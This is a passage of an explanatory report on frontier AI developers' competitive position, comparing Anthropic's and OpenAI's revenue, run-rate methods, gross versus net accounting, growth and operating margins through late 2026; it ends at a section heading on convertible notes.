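# Indicators of competitive position and market concentration among frontier AI developers

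## The companies, how they earn money and what an indicator can show

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Such training costs so much that only a few companies attempt it, and most of them compete for the same customers. Outsiders judge each one's strength by indicators such as revenue, customer numbers, cash, computing power and how often it releases a new model. Investors use these indicators to price shares. Competition authorities use them to decide whether too few firms control a market, and AI safety researchers use them to guess how much commercial pressure a company is under when it decides whether a model is ready to release.

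### The companies

| Developer | Models or assistant | Ownership in December 2026 | Where the company's income comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude | Independent, listed since November 2026 | Usage fees, subscriptions |
| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT | Independent, private | Subscriptions, business services, usage fees, advertising |
| Google | Gemini | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Advertising, cloud computing, subscriptions |
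| SpaceX | Grok | AI business inside SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Satellite internet, launches, leased computing power, Grok, the social network X |
| Meta | Meta AI | Listed | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| Amazon | Nova, Ergo | Listed | Retail, cloud computing |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Chinese start-up | Usage fees, subscriptions |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund | Usage fees |

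Anthropic and OpenAI are the two large independents. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and its shares now trade on the Nasdaq. Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The directors of such a corporation must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

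Google, SpaceX, Meta and Amazon develop models inside much larger businesses, which changes what they can afford. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Alphabet's revenue from search and related products at $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's entire revenue in the same quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A company with Alphabet's search business can run a model at a loss for years. Its revenue from AI is also harder to measure from outside, because Gemini contributes to both search and cloud and neither total isolates its share.

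The leading Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amazon has now done the same with Ergo.

An independently owned company can still depend on its rivals. Google competes with Anthropic, but it is also one of Anthropic's investors and largest suppliers of computing power, and it sells Claude to its own cloud customers, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile that draws on the S-1. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok and also leases computers to it. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Because of ties like these, when one of these companies has a good year, another often shares in the gains.

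### How they earn money

Anthropic's largest revenue channel is usage. Other companies connect their software to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Sacra lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If an AI agent reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 100,000 while fixing a bug, the job costs $8 for reading and $2 for writing, or $10 before discounts. The same job would cost $5 with Sonnet 5.5 and $25 with Fable 5.1. Usage revenue can shrink fast, and it can grow very fast even without new customers, because agents take on longer jobs.

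Subscriptions bring in steadier revenue than usage fees. An individual pays $20 a month for Claude Pro, or $100 or $200 for a plan with higher limits, and the developer bears the cost of serving heavy users within those limits. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees, 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Business contracts often combine the two, charging a fee per employee plus a fee for tokens.

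A good deal of this selling goes through cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their cloud platforms, where a large company can buy it under a contract it already has. The developer gains customers it might never have reached, but its model sits on the same shelf as its rivals', and the partner usually keeps part of the price. (Whether a company counts the customer's full payment or only its own share affects comparisons of revenue a great deal.)

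OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and shows them to free users and to subscribers on its cheap Go plan, according to Li, in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎*. Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026) explains that the advertisements usually appear after an answer and that most advertisers pay per click or by results. By the end of August the business was already bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, though this was no more than a fortieth of OpenAI's revenue at the time. Free users make up most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, and advertising lets OpenAI earn money from those who will never subscribe. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and uses that promise as a selling point.

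An open-weight developer can have a very popular model but modest revenue, because anyone with enough computers can serve the model. Fireworks, an American company, sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model.

A developer can earn money through any of these channels only once it has a model. Before that, it pays for chips and data centers, many experiments (a lot of which fail), the training run and testing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development of future models, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Kahn describes the larger sum as computing and infrastructure, but it probably includes staff and other costs too, since Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent only about $8.9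 billion on all computing in those six months. Either way, most of the money went on models that were not yet earning anything. Even large sales may not cover a developer's costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and still lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

The timing makes this riskier. Developers reserve computing power years ahead, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its large computing contracts by value. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A company that has spent heavily on a model therefore wants to start selling it soon, before a rival's newer model takes its expected customers.

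### Position, concentration and power

The claims "Anthropic is ahead", "a few companies control AI" and "these companies can charge what they like" can each be true without the others, though people often treat them as versions of one claim.

Competitive position is a company's ability to win and keep customers, capital, computing power and staff against its rivals. Market concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a defined market, so it describes the market as a whole rather than any one company. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable.

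Here is an invented market with four developers, whose shares of sales change with each new model:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Developer B | 30% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Developer C | 15% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Developer D | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The leader changes every quarter, so anyone tracking competitive position would report large changes over the year. But A, B and C together hold 95% of sales throughout. The sizes of the market shares stay the same, and only the companies holding them change. A measure that uses only those sizes, such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index that competition authorities favor, is therefore the same in all four quarters.

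The table does not show whether B had market power when it led. Suppose B has 100 customers who each pay $10 and cost $4 to serve, for a profit of $600. If it raises the price to $11, it earns $7 from each remaining customer. Its profit rises to $630 if 10 customers leave but falls to $595 if 15 leave. Whether the increase raises profit depends on how easily customers can switch, which in turn depends on their contracts, their habits and how much software they have built around one model.

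The real market has some of this churn. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. When Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its S-1 in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but said that "the lead could be fleeting" and that no single company was likely to take the whole market. However, You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys computing power, which produces better AI. If the loop were strong enough, a lead would grow until nobody could catch up. So far it has not protected OpenAI, which had far more revenue than Anthropic at the start of 2025 but less by August 2026. One reversal is weak evidence that another will follow, though, and a lead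 may become harder to overturn as the sums grow.

The evidence on market power is even thinner. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would not be expected of a company free to set its own prices. But even a monopolist would cut prices somewhat if computing became cheaper. Sacra also cites one customer, the contract-review software maker Spellbook, that was able to move much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

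### What an indicator can show

Competitive position is an ability, so it is visible only in its results. An indicator is an observable stand-in for something not directly observed. For example, revenue stands in for a company's ability to win customers, and the number of chips it runs stands in for its ability to train the next model.

Indicators can rank the same companies differently. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later recalled, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because revenue is income and a data center is a cost. Anthropic later overtook OpenAI in revenue, but it is far behind among ordinary users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast of US use in 2026 by the research firm Emarketer, with ChatGPT at 36.6%, Gemini at 27.4% and Claude at 5.4%.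 Both rankings can be correct, because they measure success with different customers.

Readers can catch most of the errors people make with these indicators by asking what each one counts, who reports it and why, and what else could change it.

A revenue figure often covers more than its name suggests. SpaceX reported third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for its AI business, up from $2.56 billion a quarter earlier. That total also includes X and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). SpaceX did not identify its customers' industries, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Part of the growth came from rivals renting computing capacity, so the increase cannot all be credited to Grok. Anthropic's payments count as revenue for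 SpaceX's AI business, even though Anthropic was using the capacity to compete with Grok.

The source of a figure matters most when a company does not have to publish accounts. Listed companies report under common accounting rules and face legal liability for serious misstatements. OpenAI's numbers mostly reach the public through leaks and through what it tells investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one person familiar with what the company had told its investors. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put annualized revenue at $50 billion, where earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number. A company raising money has a reason to prefer a flattering method, and readers usually cannot check the motives of a person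 who leaks a figure. Public filings deserve more trust but not complete trust, because a company files an S-1 to sell shares and chooses which of its own measures to present alongside the required ones.

A company's profit can also change for reasons unrelated to its own AI models. Alphabet's net income fell 24% in the third quarter of 2026, but this is almost no evidence of how Gemini is doing. Operating income, the profit from Alphabet's own business, rose 30%. Most of the difference between the two came from shares Alphabet holds in other companies, on which it lost $8.66 billion after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier.

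These questions bear on safety because a developer earns nothing from a model while testing it, but still has to pay for computing and compete with rivals' releases. Competition and investors may therefore affect how long a developer tests a model, what safeguards it adds and whether it releases the model at all. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that stronger safeguards can delay releases, according to Sacra's summary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to automate its research. Rijo reports that Anthropic added a week later that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy treats AI as dramatically accelerating progress. Commercial pressure can also favor caution, since business customers and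 shareholders have reason to avoid a company whose model causes a disaster. A filing can establish that a company feels such pressures and has told its investors about them, but finding out whether they have changed a release requires examining the releases.

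## Revenue and its growth

Revenue is the money customers pay for a company's products in a given period, before any costs. Companies report it by the quarter and the year, but an annual total is out of date before it is published if the company is growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Frontier developers and their investors therefore usually quote a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year.

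### Run rate

In its simplest form,

run rate = revenue of the latest month × 12.

A company that took in $100 million last month has a run rate of $1.2 billion. If revenue is the same every month, the run rate equals annual revenue. If revenue is growing, the run rate is higher than the past year's revenue because the company took in less in earlier months.

Suppose revenue grows by 10% a month. The latest month brought in $100 million, so the month before it brought in $100 million ÷ 1.1, or $90.9 million, and the month before that $82.6 million. The earliest of the twelve months brought in only $35.0 million. Together they come to about $750 million, and the run rate of $1.2 billion is 1.6 times that. The gap depends heavily on the growth rate:

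| Monthly growth | Revenue, past 12 months | Run rate | Run rate ÷ past revenue | Revenue, next 12 months if growth continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $1,200m | $1,200m | 1.0 | $1,200m |
| 5% | $931m | $1,200m | 1.3 | $1,671m |
| 10% | $750m | $1,200m | 1.6 | $2,352m |
| 20% | $533m | $1,200m | 2.3 | $4,750m |

So a run rate overstates the past year of a growing company and understates its next year, unless growth stops.

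Run rates can far exceed actual revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate above $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was about $4.6 billion, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The ratio was still about two in September 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion and Sacra's customer figures implied revenue of about $35 billion over the previous twelve months. OpenAI expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the run rate it hoped to reach by December.

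Companies also calculate run rate differently. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, and thirteen windows make 364 days. Calendar months vary in length, so if a company sold the same amount every day, multiplying a month's sales by 12 would count 336 days of sales in February and 372 in March, and its run rate would rise by almost 11% between the two months.

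Multiplying by 13 still magnifies anything unusual in the four-week window. If a few large customers spend $500 million in that window on a one-time project, the run rate rises by $6.5 billion and falls again when they finish. Anthropic warns in its filing that holidays can move the figure, and that it may include revenue from customers later found to have broken the company's usage policies.

OpenAI's method is less clear. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says it combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, based on recent usage. The result depends on how much growth the projection assumes. For example, a company might earn $100 million a month from subscriptions and another $100 million from usage, with usage revenue recently growing by 5% a month. Its run rate would be $2.4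 billion if it assumed that usage would stay level, or $2.87 billion if it assumed that the growth would continue for a year. Landymore does not specify which assumption OpenAI makes.

Annualized revenue also depends on the length of the base period, which Forlini notes may be a quarter, a month or a single day. For the company growing at 10% a month, multiplying the latest quarter by four gives $1.09 billion, 9% less than multiplying the latest month by twelve. Some companies instead add up the value of contracts covering the next twelve months. Journalists often call all of these "annual recurring revenue", a term that software companies traditionally used for subscriptions under contract. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell is usage, which customers have not promised to repeat. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University quoted by 董, compares the fixation on annualized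 revenue to studying a kindergartner's report card.

A run rate can be checked against actual revenue, because in a business that grows fairly steadily, four times a quarter's revenue should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* makes this comparison for Anthropic's second quarter of 2026, which annualizes to $46 billion, against the $47 billion run rate the company disclosed in May. The third quarter annualizes to $67.8 billion, which lies between the run rates for the end of July ($65 billion) and the end of September ($71 billion). OpenAI's figures also match. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion annualizes to $40 billion, and its co-founder Greg Brockman gave staff the same figure as the run rate in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65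 billion pre-IPO* (2026). This agreement makes it unlikely that either company was inflating its run rate much through the choice of window or projection.

### Gross and net revenue

Two companies can annualize their sales in the same way but count sales through partners, mainly the large cloud platforms, differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, a method known as gross reporting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI reports net revenue, which includes only its own share.

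Suppose that the provider keeps $20 and that the developer spends $40 on serving the customer. (Both numbers are invented.) The accounts would look like this:

| | Gross method | Net method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Provider's cut, as an expense | $20 | none |
| Cost of serving the customer | $40 | $40 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

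The developer ends up with the same $40 either way, but the gross method makes its revenue look 25% larger and its profit margin look smaller. The two methods can also show different growth. If customers switch from buying directly to buying the same service through a cloud provider, and pay as much as before, net revenue falls while gross revenue does not change.

US accounting rules let a developer report either gross or net revenue, depending on its role in the sale. A principal provides the product itself and counts the whole price, while an agent arranges the sale for someone else and counts only its commission or share. In *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says the classification depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She says two companies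 with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate.

This difference explains how OpenAI's reported run rate could drop from almost $70 billion to $50 billion within ten days without any loss of sales. Mills (2026) reported the larger figure in *Scoop* on September 29. It came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, and Mills' sources said it was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. The smaller figure followed OpenAI's own method. AI stocks still fell sharply, according to the headline of Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Some people took the discrepancy as an admission that the business was weaker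 than OpenAI had claimed.

Mills had also reported in September that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of July. This rapid growth was probably real, not the result of comparing a gross figure for September with a net figure for July, and only the level of the run rate was on a different basis. A run rate of $50 billion after 70% growth implies about $29 billion at the start of July, which is consistent with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion, or $27 billion annualized.

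### Comparing the third quarter

Early reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion, a ratio of 1.68. Anthropic's later filing gave $16.96 billion, which raises the ratio to 1.70. But both ratios compare a gross figure with one that is at least partly net.

One correction is to scale up OpenAI's revenue. If grossing up raised its run rate from $50 billion to $70 billion, the same factor raises its quarterly revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead shrinks to a ratio of 1.2. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that a ratio from late September held for the whole quarter, and the $70 billion was itself rounded.

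Anthropic's revenue can also be adjusted downward. A person familiar with the company's finances told Axios that net accounting would cut its revenue by 6% to 10%.

| Basis | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As each company reports | $16.96bn | $10bn | 1.7 |
| Both gross (OpenAI × 70/50) | $16.96bn | $14bn | 1.2 |
| Both net (Anthropic minus 6–10%) | $15.3–15.9bn | $10bn | 1.5–1.6 |

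Both corrected rows compare like with like, but they disagree, apparently because OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share of what customers pay. In the grossed-up figure, OpenAI's partners keep $20 billion of $70 billion, or 29%, while Anthropic's keep 6% to 10%. The two companies were fairly close on gross revenue, which is the better measure of how much customers spend on each company's models. Anthropic was well ahead on net revenue, which is the better measure of how much money each company has left for chips and staff.

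Both rows are rough, because OpenAI may still count some partner sales in full and the estimate for Anthropic comes from one unnamed person. According to 董, investors who tried to convert the figures concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately. Anthropic still leads in every version, so the accounting probably explains only part of its lead.

Accounting differences matter less when comparing growth, because each company is measured against its own past. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, and OpenAI's by almost 50%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) said that OpenAI had regained momentum and Anthropic's growth had slowed. Both descriptions are accurate, but Anthropic's reported revenue only slipped from 1.72 times OpenAI's in the second quarter to 1.70 times in the third.

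### Growth from 2023 to November 2026

OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 took it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye combine the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic from that point on, so that sales that moved from one to the other cancel out. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That is monthly growth of about 10% in 2024, at least 12% in 2025 and 17% in 2026. Growth rates normally fall as a company gets larger, and You and Bye call the acceleration "astonishing".

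(The $105 billion adds Anthropic's gross figure to OpenAI's net one, so it is not a clean total. The growth rates are safer, as long as neither company's mix of direct and partner sales changed much.)

The separate figures show how the lead changed hands:

| Date | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–August 2025 | $4bn | $13bn |
| Start of 2026 | $9bn | about $21bn (the rest of the combined figure) |
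| May 2026 | $47bn | not reported |
| July–August 2026 | $65bn | $40bn |
| End of September 2026 | about $71bn | about $50bn |
| End of October 2026 | $81bn | not reported |
| End of November 2026 | not reported | about $50bn |

The early Anthropic figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and Ehsan calculated the September figure. Actual revenue followed the same pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's, as calculated from the growth rate in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). A year later, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

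Anthropic's annualized revenue probably passed OpenAI's around the end of March or in April 2026, though nobody published the date. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter, to at least about $27 billion, and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue also annualizes to about $27 billion. Grossing up OpenAI's revenue by 70/50 raises its second-quarter figure to about $38 billion, which would make the date a few weeks later. By May, Anthropic was ahead on either basis.

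Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The slowdown was sharper than these figures suggest, because much of the third quarter's growth had already happened by the end of July. From then to the end of September, the run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion, or about 4.5% a month. Mowshowitz attributes the weakness to models that users disliked (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5), customers' concerns about how long Anthropic retains data from its Fable model, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. These are one commentator's suggestions, though a series of unpopular models would fit the timing.

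Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October, or 14%, to $81 billion. OpenAI's grew by nearly half in the third quarter, but at the end of November it was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier.

Quarterly figures are more reliable than run rates, but in this industry they can be old enough to give the wrong idea of current trends. The news that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had jumped to $10 billion came out around November 10, a week after the filing that showed Anthropic's slowdown. Together, the two reports suggested that OpenAI was gaining, which was a fair reading of August and September. By the time the news came out, however, Anthropic had sped up again and OpenAI had stopped growing.

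OpenAI's November figure was also about 20% below its internal target, according to the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, whom Forlini cites. That puts the target at about $62.5 billion, which matches OpenAI's October forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. Growing at a constant monthly rate from $50 billion at the end of September to reach that forecast, OpenAI would have been at $62.6 billion at the end of November. The sources partly blamed the reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending.

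Whether a company misses a revenue target depends on how ambitious the target was as well as on sales. Anthropic had told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, and it reached $65 billion. If OpenAI had set a similarly modest target, it might have met it, but its revenue would have been just as flat. OpenAI's next quarterly revenue figure may look healthy even if its run rate has not grown since September. At a constant $50 billion a year, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

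If OpenAI's run rate was also about $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion. That implies growth of roughly 9% a month since August, about half the pace of the first eight months of 2026 and close to the pace of 2024. At that rate, revenue would still almost triple each year, which cannot go on for long. In a deliberately naive exercise, You and Bye calculate that frontier AI revenue would equal today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling.

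### What drives the growth

You and Bye distinguish between growth driven by progress, meaning more capable models, and growth driven by diffusion, the spread of a technology among people who could already use it. Diffusion slows after a few years as the market fills up, but progress can sustain growth as long as models keep improving. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration in 2026 may have been a one-time jump, because coding agents became good enough for serious work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT produced a similar jump in 2023, before OpenAI's growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. But each new level of capability may start its own wave of adoption, so several more jumps could follow.

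Price cuts and customers switching between rivals also matter for judging competitive position. Revenue figures combine the effects of all four causes, which are difficult to separate.

Better models lead existing customers to hand over more and longer tasks. This effect may be large, judging by the net revenue retention in Anthropic's filing. Net revenue retention measures how much a group of customers pays now compared with a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo, so customers from a year before were paying about nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold. If both figures cover the same period, roughly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier. Some of the increase is due to wider adoption, though, because a company that first bought Claude for ten engineers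 may since have given it to a thousand.

Wider adoption also brings in new customers. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. That increase includes existing customers who began spending more, since a customer that went from $20,000 to $180,000 would count as an addition. Given the retention figure, many of the 11,900 had probably been smaller customers a year earlier. Much of OpenAI's growth came from business customers. Its business run rate doubled in the third quarter to about half of the $50 billion total, an increase of around $12.5 billion. Mills reports that OpenAI also gained more consumer revenue in that quarter than in all of 2025.

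A price cut lowers revenue at first and raises it only if customers respond strongly enough. After a cut of 20%, customers must use 25% more before revenue is back where it started. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, which is plausible if they attracted many new users, but no published figure shows what OpenAI would have earned without them. For Anthropic, adding back the $600 million that it attributes to lower prices puts third-quarter growth at 52% instead of 47%, assuming the same usage. (Usage would presumably have been lower at the old prices, so this overstates what Anthropic gave up.)

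Customers taken from a rival are different, because their money leaves one company when it arrives at the other. Here is an invented market in which A earns $60 and B earns $40:

| What happens | A | B | A's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| Every customer doubles its spending | $120 | $80 | 60% |
| Both cut prices by 20% and usage rises by 50% | $72 | $48 | 60% |
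| Customers worth $15 move from A to B | $45 | $55 | 45% |

In the second and third rows, A and B could both announce record growth without either gaining on the other. Better models, adoption and price cuts can also favor one company. If only A's customers double their spending, A's share rises to 75%, but seeing this requires both companies' growth figures. A customer's move from A to B changes the companies' relative position whatever else is happening in the market.

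Revenue figures contain little direct evidence of customers switching between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI grew at nearly the same rate in the third quarter, so net switching between them was probably small, though large flows in both directions could have canceled out. Switching looks more likely in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's stayed flat. OpenAI's flat run rate means that either few customers left or spending by others made up for the loss. Anthropic's growth may also have come from existing customers using more. Customer surveys and card-spending data can provide better evidence of switching than company totals because they track individual buyers.

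### Leaked, announced and audited figures

Some of the figures in this section have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion comes from annual accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company's 2026 revenue comes from accounts that it filed with the regulator but that are unaudited. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Because revenue grew so fast, about 88% of Anthropic's total from January 2025 through September 2026 was still unaudited.

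Anthropic's run rate also appears in the filing, but no outsider has verified it, and standard accounting rules do not define it. Figures from company announcements and messages to staff have weaker support, and leaked figures, such as OpenAI's quarterly ones, have the weakest.

Before October 2026, most figures for Anthropic were also leaks, and they closely match the filing. In August, Fortune (2026) described documents showing first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion, the same number as in the filing, and cautioned that the figures "could be revised". The documents showed more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter, and the filing shows $11.555 billion. The third-quarter figure in Wheatley (2026), *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, was less than 1% too low. The most misleading number of the year was OpenAI's $70 billion. No miscalculation has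 been reported, but the people repeating it did not know that it was a gross figure. The definition of a leaked revenue figure therefore seems to deserve more suspicion than the amount.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, included accounts only up to June. The first amendment, a week later, added third-quarter accounts, which showed the slowdown and the $600 million effect of lower prices. The second, on November 10, added the run rate for the end of October, which the first amendment had left blank. Together, the three documents let readers compare Anthropic's run rate with its quarterly revenue and see how much of its growth came from large customers. The cover states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

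Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them. Readers therefore cannot calculate its net revenue from its gross revenue and have to rely on the anonymous estimate that the two differ by 6% to 10%. If that estimate is right, the partners keep about 15 to 25 cents of each dollar of sales they handle.

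Anthropic also does not report how many tokens it processes for customers or what it earns per token, so readers cannot tell how much of its revenue growth comes from higher usage and how much from price changes. Strauss and O'Reilly want the regulator to require these figures, with a common definition of a token, much as it already requires oil and gas producers to report their output and average prices. An explanation of the choice between gross and net revenue may come sooner. Axios expects the regulator to release its correspondence with Anthropic about the filing, which should include the company's reasons for treating itself as the principal.

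## Profit, cash and computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI grew at nearly the same rate in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI lost far more. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. OpenAI's was about $13.5 billion, more than its revenue for the quarter, according to the Financial Times figures in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. How long either company can keep competing depends on how much cash it has, how fast it spends it and how much computing power it has already agreed to buy.

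### Operating profit and adjusted margin

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and gains or losses on investments and debt. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. Anthropic's operating margin was 8.4% in the second quarter and −3.3% in the third.

News reports gave much higher figures for the third quarter, 11% or 15%. Both are "adjusted" margins, which leave out costs that the company considers unrepresentative. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed a figure of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Bloomberg reported 11% before Anthropic had filed its third-quarter accounts, and Mowshowitz repeated that figure in October. The difference is about $700 million of profit. The slightly lower revenue figure in the early reports is too small to explain it, so the cost estimate or the definition of "adjusted" must also have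 been different.

Anthropic's version leaves out pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. Working backward from the 15% gives a rough size for each part:

| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −$0.6bn |
| Donation matching, added back | $2.0bn |
| Pay in shares, added back (implied) | about $1.1bn |
| Adjusted operating income, 15% of revenue | about $2.5bn |

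Companies exclude pay in shares from the adjusted margin because it uses no cash. But employees accept shares in place of salary, and each new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. If the share price fell far enough, staff might want cash instead, and that cost would reduce the adjusted margin. The adjusted margin is therefore a reasonable guide to whether Anthropic is running down its cash, but not to whether its revenue covers the full cost of its staff.

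The adjusted margin still includes the main cause of the third-quarter loss, the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on computing under short-term contracts. Anthropic told investors that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo, but did not give the difference in price. If the same capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have broken even without any adjustment. The loss is better evidence that Anthropic had reserved too little computing power in advance than that it sells its models below cost.

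OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss is better compared with Anthropic's $567 million loss than with Anthropic's 15% margin, because both losses include pay in shares and the margin does not. With that pay included, OpenAI's operating margin was about −135%, or roughly −96% if its revenue is grossed up.

### The loss on convertible notes

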